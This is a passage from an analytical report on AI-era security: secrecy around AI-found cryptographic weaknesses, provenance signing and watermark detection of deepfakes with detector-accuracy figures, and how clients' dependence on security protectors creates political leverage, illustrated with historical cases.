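The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The two messages are compatible. The NSA warned that adversaries already record encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a military secret may still matter in 20 years.

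British officials were calmer. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC urged organisations to act quickly within its existing timetable, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Modern AI companies can probably change their systems faster than a hospital full of old equipment can, so their earlier date need not mean that they know of a danger the British agency is hiding.

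A separate discovery added to the confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It had first shared the work with the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside experts who examine cryptographic results found by AI. Soghoian reports that within a week, outside cryptographers had judged the attack interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. They could reach a public verdict because they had the paper, but for the secret discovery the public has only the word of the companies and governments that know about it.

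### Was the secrecy justified?

There is a good case for withholding the method. The usual 90 days of silence gives a software company time to distribute a patch, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Publishing a working attack at the start of that process would help attackers more than defenders. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, also stresses that a result can astonish cryptographers without letting anyone read real traffic, so silence does not imply that someone can read it.

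People could not tell how serious a threat OpenAI's and Anthropic's nonpublic cryptography research posed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes dire speculation in the absence of information, including fears that banks were days from being exposed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to replace their cryptography without enough testing, causing outages.

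Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could do the same. The NSA told operators to remove several methods that the government does not approve, without saying that any of them was broken. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda has already inferred from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of algorithms, may be open to attack without a quantum computer. If he is right, rivals have a good idea where to look, while the hospital still has to plan around a rumour. The case for hiding the algorithms' names is therefore weaker than the case for hiding the method, although official confirmation would remove any doubt about where rivals should use their compute.

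In the meantime, the discoverers know which of their own systems to move first and can influence what everyone else learns. Someone who knew before 2 December could also have made money from the market's reaction, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

The NSA may have gained more than the companies, because it could use a weakness to read other countries' messages before those countries repair it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that the agency is considering a requirement to get a "first look" at significant findings and may also require security clearances for sensitive work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make such decisions.

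Castro (2026) objects in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead. One of the unnamed sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak publicly, with NIST, the civilian standards agency, representing the government instead of the NSA. These cryptographers could confirm how serious the problem is without publishing the attack.

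Early knowledge gave the companies and the NSA influence over timing, but they do not control the remedy. The post-quantum standards are public, and a hospital can adopt them without buying anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. Whitehouse estimates that the standards already protect about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything.

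### Pooling what everyone sees

Organisations can also pool their information. In the earlier calculation, ten vendors that each protect a different 2% of targets would together recognise an attack as soon as a single vendor protecting 20%, provided that they share everything immediately. Sector groups, often called information sharing and analysis centres, do this for hospitals, banks or power companies. Members tell each other about attacks and share the addresses and file fingerprints to block. Many of these groups rely on membership fees, which a small hospital may struggle to afford, and a warning is little use to a member with nobody on duty to act on it.

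National response teams collect reports from many sectors and can add secret intelligence. They also help organisations that no vendor would find profitable to serve. But a state cannot see inside private networks unless their owners report attacks or install government sensors. Companies may hesitate to report an attack for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gave them a legal framework for sharing such data with the government, but it lapsed in October 2025. Paulus recommends that the EU create a similar framework.

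Compulsory reporting gives a wider view of attacks, as Japan's figures show, but it is slower. If an automated attacker hits one new organisation every hour, a report that takes three days, as Japan's rules allow, arrives after 72 more attacks. Such reports can reveal a trend or help catch the attacker, but blocking the attack requires machines to exchange data within minutes.

Public vulnerability databases describe known flaws, not attacks in progress. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database gives each flaw a number so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as the flaw's severity, and many security products read these entries automatically. Paulus expects that if the databases stopped working, repairs would slow down everywhere and some automated tools would fail. Software makers now report many times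 more flaws than they did a year ago, which makes a shared catalogue more necessary and harder to maintain.

Their funding has been fragile. CISA pays the American non-profit MITRE to run the CVE database. In April 2025, MITRE announced that the money was ending and the database would shut down. The government extended the funding the next day, but only for eleven months. The EU launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025, but it takes its information from the CVE database and so could not yet replace it. Paulus suggests that the EU's cybersecurity agency or its German counterpart pay for the CVE database, perhaps together with others.

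Money alone would not produce a shared source of live telemetry, because the data belongs to vendors and their customers and contains details of how each customer's network works. A vendor that shared all of it would also give competitors the main thing that makes its product better than theirs.

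## Who can certify that a recording or image is authentic?

A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, and anyone can check the signature later with free software. This kind of protection needs no private store of customers' data, and the leading AI firms have hardly any technical advantage in providing it. However, some of them help decide which signatures people's devices accept, and Google controls a widely used hidden watermark for AI-made media.

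Fakes already cause harm. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) lists this year's cases, including fake videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy, used to promote investment scams. A hospital might face a fake video of its chief executive announcing that the emergency department has closed, or a doctored photograph in a compensation claim.

### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about where it came from and how it was changed. The main open standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and the public knows them as Content Credentials. If the hospital films a real statement by its chief executive, the standard works as follows:

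1. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as the time of filming, and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
3. When someone trims the video, the editing program logs the change, computes a new hash and signs again.
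4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the signer's public key. The key comes in a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. The software then looks for that authority on a trust list.

C2PA (2025) points out that other systems for digital trust have relied on such chains of certificates for decades. A successful check shows that a recognised device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real, because a camera can film a screen. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's technology can verify that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat display, though the service covers only still images.

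The most common failure is that the record gets lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploads, screenshots, resizing and format changes can all remove it. Many genuine photographs never had a record, so a missing record proves very little. As a backup, the standard allows a watermark or a visual fingerprint to link a file to its record. These survive moderate changes to the file, according to the website imgkey.

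A faulty or stolen key does more damage, because it lets a forger produce records that pass the check. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* reports that a signing flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera became known in September 2025. According to imgkey, the flaw let people forge records without having the camera. The affected certificates were marked as untrusted until Nikon corrected the camera's software. Such a step also takes away honest photographers' proof that their images are authentic.

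The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December may also affect C2PA signatures. C2PA permits signatures that use 256-bit elliptic curves, which Valsorda suspects are affected. If he is right, someone who could exploit the weakness might forge the signature of any device that uses those curves, and device makers would have to switch to post-quantum signatures.

### Hidden watermarks

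A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot that would remove a signed record. Google's SynthID is the best documented system. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for images. After a generator produces a picture, a neural network called an encoder adds an invisible pattern to its pixels. A second network, the decoder, later scores how likely any picture is to contain the pattern. The pattern can also carry a message, and the version Google offers partners fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, enough to identify which company's model made it.

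Gowal and colleagues tested that version on 10,000 photographs altered in 30 ways, such as cropping or compression. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake, it recognised 99.72% of marked images even with each alteration at its most severe. The next best system recognised 83.37%. Google ran this test on its own product. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that there is no evaluation of SynthID as OpenAI uses it.

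The test also covered everyday changes more than deliberate attacks. An attacker can have another AI model redraw the picture, which may remove the mark, or can add a mark to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as fake. The simplest way to avoid SynthID is to use a generator that never adds it. The encoder marks the picture after the model generates it, so someone running an open-weight image model on their own computer can skip that step.

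Google has a security reason to keep control of the decoder. Gowal and colleagues explain that if outsiders can run it freely, they can search for tiny changes that make it fail. Limiting queries slows the search. Digital signatures don't have this problem, since anyone can check a signature with a public key, which doesn't help them forge one. Gowal and colleagues want to give watermarks the same property, but list it as future work.

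### Judging a file by its content

When a file has no record or mark, a classifier can still estimate whether it is synthetic. Developers train the classifier on real and fake examples, and it learns to detect the statistical traces that generators leave. It gives each new file a score and flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold.

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the files it flags. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real images, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged images are fake.

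In general, if a share *b* of items is fake and the detector flags a share *t* of the fakes and a share *f* of the real items, then:

share of flagged items that are fake = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

| Items that are fake | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged | Flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
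| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |

When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged images that are fake far more than catching more fakes does. Watermarks are attractive mainly because their detectors raise few false alarms. At the accuracy Google reports, if 1% of all images were AI-made and all of those were watermarked, 91% of flagged images would be AI-made. If only half of the AI-made images were watermarked, the share would still be 83%, but the detector would miss about half of them.

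A detector with many false alarms can still be useful for screening. In the first example, only five of the 9,410 images that the detector passes are fake, so staff could concentrate on the 590 it flags. They shouldn't reject a patient's claim because of a flag alone.

### How accurate are the detectors?

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on five-second videos of one person speaking to an audience, an interviewer or a camera. The collection has 271 real clips and 2,420 fakes from seven recent video generators. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing gives 50%. The detectors scored between 44% and 70%, compared with 76% to 94% on an older collection.

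Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched real and fake video clips without sound. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. At those rates, if 1% of videos were fake, only about 2% of the videos that viewers flagged would actually be fake. Fakes were even harder to recognise when one generator, LTX 2.3, made them from a frame of a real video. The volunteers called 25% of these clips fake, about the same share as for real clips. Several detectors did much better than people on these clips, presumably by using traces that people cannot see.

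The detectors did poorly partly because all nine were trained on old data, a collection published in 2019. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on videos from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo. Its average score rose from 76% to 82%, and its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%. But it did not improve on Kling 3.0, and training on videos from a different generator, LTX, lowered the average to 72%. A detector's owner therefore has to keep retraining it, without knowing in advance which examples will help.

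Commercial products vary just as much. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on the same 79 fake and 21 real images. The table shows all five commercial services, three general AI models and one open-source detector.

| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial service | 99% | 14% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial service | 84% | 10% |
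| TruthScan | Commercial service | 35% | 0% |
| Hive | Commercial service | 30% | 0% |
| Sightengine | Commercial service | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini | General AI model | 52% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General AI model | 35% | 0% |
| GPT | General AI model | 23% | 10% |
| dima806 | Open-source detector | 100% | 90% |

Deshmukh and colleagues chose difficult cases, such as genuine photographs with one small AI edit, and most of the images were tiny. Their test was a stress test, so the results do not predict accuracy in ordinary use. *Abductive Corroboration* cites earlier tests in which a Hive model correctly classified 98% of 630 artworks and all of another 200 images, which shows how much the choice of images matters.

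Hive and TruthScan usually gave fakes higher scores than real images, but many fakes still scored below the 50% cut-off that Deshmukh and colleagues applied to every detector. A customer could lower the cut-off to catch more fakes, but this would also cause more false alarms.

The test included only 21 real images, too few to measure the false-alarm rates that matter most. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of real images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 21. If 1% of all images were fake, the rates measured for Neural Defend, the best detector overall, imply that only about 7% of the images it flagged would be fake. A hospital would need to test any of these products on thousands of its own ordinary images before relying on it.

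Tests on material from social media are also discouraging. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on deepfakes shared in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

### Does compute matter here?

Compute hardly matters for signed records. A phone can sign or check a file in a fraction of a second, and a large company's extra computing power does not make a signature more valid.

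Watermarks need slightly more computing power. Google aims for the mark to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate an image. Gowal and colleagues expect checking for watermarks to take more computing power than adding them, because websites may eventually run the decoder on most of what people share. A firm checking the whole web needs a great deal of computing power that a hospital checking one photograph would not.

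Deshmukh and colleagues found that two specialist companies beat all seven general AI models in a test of classifiers, the area where one might most expect frontier AI holders to lead. One of the 24 open-source detectors, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, also ranked fakes above real images better than any of the general models did. The laboratories have since released stronger models, which may do better, but the test provides no evidence that general ability makes a model good at detecting fakes.

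An AI firm's main advantage is owning a popular generator, because it can mark everything the generator makes and produce unlimited examples for training a detector. Others may not be allowed to train on the generator's output. For example, Shykula and colleagues made their commercial fakes through a platform whose terms forbid using them for training, so researchers may use those clips only to test detectors.

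### Who controls each method?

Checking a signature is cheap, but somebody still has to decide whose signatures count.

| Method | Who can supply the proof | Who can get in the way | Can outsiders check without the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | Makers of cameras and software with an accepted certificate | Certificate authorities, trust-list managers, platforms that remove records | Yes |
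| SynthID in images, video and sound | Google and its partners | Google or the partner that runs the detector | No |
| Classifier | Anyone who can build one | The vendor, if it hosts the service | Yes, with an open-source detector |

C2PA tightened its control over the trust list in 2026. Until the end of 2025, a product developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join an interim list, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. Now a product that conforms to C2PA's rules needs a certificate that traces back to an authority on the official list, and conforming viewers must consult that list (Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*). The tighter rules should keep out careless signers. At first, however, makers only had to declare that they met the requirements, because audits would have delayed the launch (Trust Over IP's *The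 C2PA Conformance Program*, 2025).

C2PA's steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Meta, so leading AI firms help to govern its list of recognised authorities. They share this role with others, such as Sony, which co-chairs C2PA. If C2PA stopped recognising the authority behind the hospital's camera, the signatures on its videos would remain mathematically correct, but conforming software would no longer show them as trusted. The hospital could switch to another brand, with some inconvenience and cost.

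Platforms may have more everyday influence than anyone on the list. If a social network strips the record from the chief executive's statement, the public can't check the statement there, even if the hospital signed it properly. The network can also decide whether to show a label and what it looks like.

Google has more direct control over SynthID. It opened its detector website to everyone in October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site has daily limits, bans automated bulk checks and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. A hospital could therefore use the site to check a suspicious photograph, but not to screen all its incoming mail. OpenAI says it offers automated checks of its own content to organisations that apply, and decides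 on applications case by case.

### What people were using in 2026

SynthID has spread quickly. By May, Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos and the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio, according to Rijo, and people now make about a million checks a day. But the public detector covers only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. A notice on the website reads, "This is not a general AI detector." Apple is due to join soon, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

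More devices are signing what they record. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app, and in May Google was extending the feature to video on the Pixel 8 and later models (9to5Google). Search Engine Journal reported that Instagram would start labelling such pictures as camera-captured. In October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British government trial of the technology. These examples show that large organisations have adopted the standard, but not how often a record survives until someone looks at it. OpenAI warns about lost records but gives no figures.

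The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) writes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine") that people once expected C2PA records to expose fakes, but now that AI footage looks real, their role is shifting to proving that genuine footage is genuine. That suits the hospital, which can't make forgers label their work but can sign its own statements. The public would then have to learn to distrust unsigned ones.

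### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that they are AI-made (FEDIL's *AI Act update*). The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market have had to comply since 2 December 2026, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave them extra time, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

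Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to another law firm, Cobalt. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Content in circulation before 2 August needs no mark. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL).

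The law should greatly increase the share of AI content with a mark. OpenAI, for example, extended its marking to text in the EU in October to comply. The Act does not require companies to use SynthID, but a small developer may find it easier to adopt Google's system than to build one, which would bring more of the checking under Google's control. The rules will do little to stop a criminal who uses an open-weight model and ignores them. They could even help the criminal if people come to assume that unmarked content is real.

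### Spreading the control

Because C2PA is an open standard, anyone can write software that creates or reads its records, and several companies compete to issue certificates. One of them, SSL.com, uses *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* to advertise that it is on the official list. Competition protects the hospital from an authority that raises its prices or refuses to serve it. But having more authorities also raises the risk of a wrongly issued certificate, because viewers trust every authority on the list. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly issuing a certificate in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10% with ten authorities and 39% with fifty.

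Different organizations can also publish their own trust lists. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry body, runs a list of verified publishers that includes Agence France-Presse and Ireland's RTÉ (IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List*). A health ministry could publish a similar list of hospitals at little cost and without an AI company's permission. Most people would still see only the lists that their phone, browser or social network uses by default, so the makers of those products would keep much of their influence.

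Checking on the user's own device removes another point of control. A phone with a stored copy of the trust list can check a record offline, so nobody can see what its owner is looking at or refuse the request. The phone needs regular updates, or it will keep accepting certificates that their issuers have withdrawn. This approach works less well for watermarks, because putting the decoder on everyone's phone would give attackers a copy to study.

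Sometimes proof is needed about a person instead of a file. A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show a website that a visitor is human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks once that the applicant is a real person who has not applied before. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it in a disguised form without seeing it. The phone can then prove to a website that it holds a signed number without revealing the number. It can also derive a different pseudonym for each website, so that a site can recognise a returning visitor but two sites cannot link their records of the same person.

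The main difficulty is limiting each person to one credential. A single issuer can do this fairly easily, but it can also shut people out of much of the internet. With ten independent issuers, none has that power, but one person might collect ten credentials unless the issuers compare their records, and comparing records weakens the privacy that the system is supposed to protect. AI leaders could gain influence here too. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded World, which scans people's irises to issue such credentials. No issuer can stop a person from selling a credential or lending it to an AI agent.

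A personhood credential would not help a hospital check a caller who sounds like one of its consultants and asks for a patient's file. The caller may well be human, but the hospital needs to know who they are. Signed records are little help during a live call, and a fraudster can use a voice generator that adds no watermark. But the hospital already knows its consultants, so the clerk can hang up and ring the number in the staff directory, or ask the caller to approve the request in the hospital's staff app.

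## When does dependence on a protector become political leverage?

A hospital can check a caller's identity by calling back, but it cannot monitor its own network all night and may depend on a single company to do so. The company has leverage only if it can use the prospect of leaving to obtain something, such as a higher fee, a share of the patient data or, from a government client, a change of policy. That depends on the client's alternatives and on what the company would lose if the relationship ended. Historically, some protectors have taken over their clients, but some weak clients have also got their way with much stronger protectors.

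### Protection as a business

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly compares the making of European states to a protection racket. He defines a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and then sells protection against it. A protector is legitimate if it sells needed protection against a danger it has little control over, especially if no competitor charges less. Tilly argues that many governments don't qualify as legitimate, because they exaggerate or provoke foreign threats and because their own demands may be the largest threat their citizens face.

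Tilly takes the accounting from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can hold off enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes. Lane calls the extra 25 million tribute, the profit from a monopoly on protection. A merchant may gain too. If he pays 10 pounds for safe access to foreign markets while his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, he has a 5-pound advantage, which Lane calls protection rent.

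Both ideas apply to AI. A firm that charges far more for cyber defence than it costs to supply collects something like tribute. A bank with early access to a strong model gains protection rent over a bank without it. A firm that chooses who gets access can therefore hand out commercial advantages and win the recipients' goodwill.

Lane also expected protectors to behave differently depending on who owned them. A government that citizens really controlled would keep both costs and tribute low. A selfish monarch would maximise tribute, and managers who owned the government would also pay themselves well. By this reasoning, a hospital should expect better terms from a monitoring service that hospitals own jointly than from one that has to satisfy investors.

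The analogy is weakest on competition. Lane thought protection tends towards monopoly, since large producers of violence are more efficient and competition between producers generally raises costs, presumably because they fight each other. But companies that sell network monitoring don't fight, and they can undercut each other's prices. Tilly also admits that his essay offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". It is most useful for prompting us to ask, of any protector, who controls the danger and how far the price exceeds the cost.

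### Mutual dependence and networks

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the standard account of dependence between countries in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). When two countries depend on each other, the one that depends less has the advantage. Keohane and Nye distinguish sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before anyone can adapt, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after the affected party has adapted as far as it can. A hospital is very sensitive to a sudden loss of its security monitoring. If it can have another company's sensors running within a month, it is not very vulnerable, and the old supplier has power over it for about a month.

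*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that the networks carrying money and data are a newer source of power, which looking at pairs of countries misses. A few hubs in these networks have far more connections than anyone else. New members join a hub because everyone they want to reach is already there, and the hub learns from the traffic it handles. Once a hub exists, a rival has to offer something better and persuade many users to move together.

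Dependence on a hub can develop without anyone planning it, as it did with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. In the 1970s the bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Other banks feared they would come to depend on it, so a group of European and American banks built a cooperative, which sent its first message in 1977. By 2016 the cooperative served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had itself become a hub.

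A government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Governments have used SWIFT for both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 the EU required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

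A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect information from internet companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the internet. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Daniel Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

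A security company with sensors in thousands of organisations is a hub of this kind. It sees what happens on its clients' networks and can stop protecting any client. A published patch is closer to an ordinary commodity, and Farrell and Newman exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure.

Keohane and Nye worried less about hubs, because they expected several to compete and lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. Keohane and Nye seem closer to right about AI models so far, since open-weight developers have matched each new level of cyber skill within months. Farrell and Newman's view fits telemetry better, because clients join the companies that already collect the most data.

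### A bargaining example

A simple bargaining model shows how a client's dependence affects the price of protection. Suppose protection is worth *V* to the client and costs the supplier *c*, and the two agree on a price *p*. The client gets *V* − *p* and the supplier gets *p* − *c*. If they don't agree, the client gets its outside option *O*, the best it can do without this supplier, and the supplier suffers a loss *L*, such as a damaged reputation or trouble with a regulator.

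Agreement therefore leaves the two of them better off by V − c − O + L in total. If they split this gain evenly, as in the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the price is:

p = c + (V − c − O − L)/2

The last term is the premium over cost, which is Lane's tribute. With V at 100 and c at 20, it varies as follows:

| Client's outside option (O) | Supplier's loss from a break (L) | Premium over cost | Price |
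|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | −10 | 10 |

A decent alternative cuts the premium from 40 to 10, even if the client never uses it. A supplier that would be harmed by losing the client also has to accept a lower premium, even when the client has no alternative. In the last row, the supplier charges below cost because losing the client would be worse.

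A supplier can demand things other than money. Suppose the first row describes a health ministry that has no alternative, and that public-purchasing rules cap the fee at 30. The supplier could still ask for a concession as burdensome to the ministry as paying another 30, such as access to medical records or a promise to drop a planned regulation. Political leverage is therefore harder to detect than overcharging, because an auditor who looked only at the fee would see a bargain.

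The example assumes that both sides know all the numbers, which they rarely do. It also treats the ministry as a single decision-maker, when the officials who negotiate may care more about avoiding blame for an outage than about the concession. But it distinguishes dependence from leverage, which people often confuse. Dependence is a low O, and leverage requires a low L as well.

### Emergencies and threats

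An emergency both raises the value of protection (V) and lowers the value of the alternative (O). Suppose a hospital normally pays 30 for protection because it has an alternative worth 60. During an attack, protection might be worth 200, while the alternative is worth nothing because it takes a month to install. The formula then gives a price of 110.

Waiting also hurts the hospital more than the supplier, so they may no longer split the gain evenly. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two parties take turns making offers, the more patient one gets more. If delay reduces the deal's value nine times as fast for the client as for the supplier, and offers follow each other quickly, the client gets about a tenth of the gain. In the table's first row, that would raise the price from 60 to 92.

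A hospital can limit this by agreeing the emergency rate in advance, while it still has alternatives. The supplier's reputation also limits it, because a supplier known for exploiting a hospital during an attack might lose other business. If that loss came to 100, an even split would set the emergency price at 60 instead of 110.

A threat to leave also has to be believable. Suppose the hospital pays 30 for a service that costs the supplier 20 to provide, and the supplier threatens to leave unless it gets another 10. If the hospital refuses and the supplier leaves, the supplier loses its current profit of 10 and also suffers L. A hospital that understands this can ignore the demand.

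The supplier may still leave one client to frighten the others. If L is 40, leaving costs it 50. If twenty other clients then each agree to pay 5 more, the supplier gains 100, for a net gain of 50. But those clients may instead start preparing alternatives. A client that raises O by 20 lowers its premium by 10, so if all twenty did this, the supplier would lose another 200. Cutting off a client to make an example of it is therefore risky, and more so when clients can switch easily.

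A protector can also have leverage without making any threat. A ministry that fears losing its supplier may avoid decisions the supplier would dislike, and outsiders would not know. Public disputes are therefore a poor guide to a protector's influence, since they occur mostly when one side has misjudged the other.

### The East India Company's subsidiary alliances

The British East India Company, a trading company with its own army, extracted a great deal from the Indian rulers it protected. Under a subsidiary alliance, a ruler paid the Company to station troops in his territory and usually gave up independent diplomacy.

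Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, had reason to want such protection. In 1795 the neighbouring Marathas had defeated its ruler, the Nizam, while the Company stayed neutral, and he had since relied on a corps of about 14,000 men under French officers. In 1798 he agreed to pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for six battalions of Company troops and to disband the French-led corps. Two years later the Company enlarged the force, and the Nizam gave up territory to pay for it. He also promised not to negotiate with other powers without the Company's consent. In 1853, after Hyderabad had built up debts over another British-led force, the Company took over the administration of Berar, a valuable cotton-growing province.

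Awadh, in the north, lost more. By 1798 its ruler owed the Company 7.6 million rupees a year. In 1801 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, pressed him into reducing his own army and ceding about half his territory in place of the payments. The Company annexed the rest in 1856, on the grounds that his successors had governed badly.

In both states, the agreement removed the ruler's outside option. Before 1798, the Nizam could have turned to his French officers. Afterwards he had no comparable force, and the soldiers he paid for answered to the Company. The Company had little to fear from a break, since it could hope to take the client's land. In the example, a supplier that would gain 40 from a break has an L of −40, which raises the premium from 40 to 60. If the client also expected to lose 40 by being conquered, the premium would be 80 and the price would be 100, the full value of the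 protection to the ruler.

The most important difference between an AI firm and the East India Company is that the firm has no army. World Politics Review's *With Friends Like These* puts the traditional boundary between a league and an empire at the point where the leading power uses force to stop a member from leaving or to make it pay more. A hospital can leave its security company when the contract ends. The East India Company also conquered states that had never been its clients, so not all of the rulers' losses were due to dependence.

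A hospital that hires an outside company to monitor its network may gradually let its own security staff go, much as the Nizam disbanded his corps. Each cut saves money and seems harmless while relations with the company are good. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the hospital may have nobody left who knows how to do the work or judge another company's offer.

### Clients who resisted

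During the Cold War, smaller allies depended on the United States for protection but did not always obey it. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), Keohane described how they bargained with Washington, formed working alliances with particular American agencies and appealed to the American public. James's *Influencing the United States* updates this work from the allies' side and groups their methods into bargaining, lobbying and bonding (building political and institutional ties with the patron). Henry Kissinger called the weaker side's advantage "the tyranny of the weak", according to New Lines Magazine.

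South Korea in 1953 is an extreme case of a dependent state with leverage over its protector. President Syngman Rhee depended on American troops for his country's survival, but opposed the armistice that Washington was negotiating with China and North Korea. In June he released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners of war, which nearly wrecked the talks. Rhee had no good alternative to American protection, but the United States wanted the war to end and could not abandon South Korea without losing what it had fought for. It offered him a defence treaty and economic aid in return for his promise not to obstruct the armistice.

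Portugal did something similar more quietly. It let the lease on an American air base in the Azores run out at the end of 1962 and allowed the Americans to stay without a new one. The Kennedy administration softened its criticism of Portuguese rule in Africa.

*The Forgotten Front* (2017), by the political scientist Walter Ladwig, examines American support for the governments of the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador against rebels at home. All three depended on American aid, yet they often refused the reforms that Washington thought necessary to win. Ladwig finds that generous aid gave the United States little influence. Once Washington had declared a client's survival vital, the client could expect the aid to continue whatever it did. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, for example, took the money and put off much of the reform.

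Aid gave more leverage when it came with tight conditions. In December 1983 Vice-President George Bush went to El Salvador and warned its leaders that they could lose American aid unless they curbed the death squads, and the killings declined. The United States had already been El Salvador's main supporter for years. The country's dependence had hardly changed, but Washington had now attached a specific demand to a threat that its leaders took seriously.

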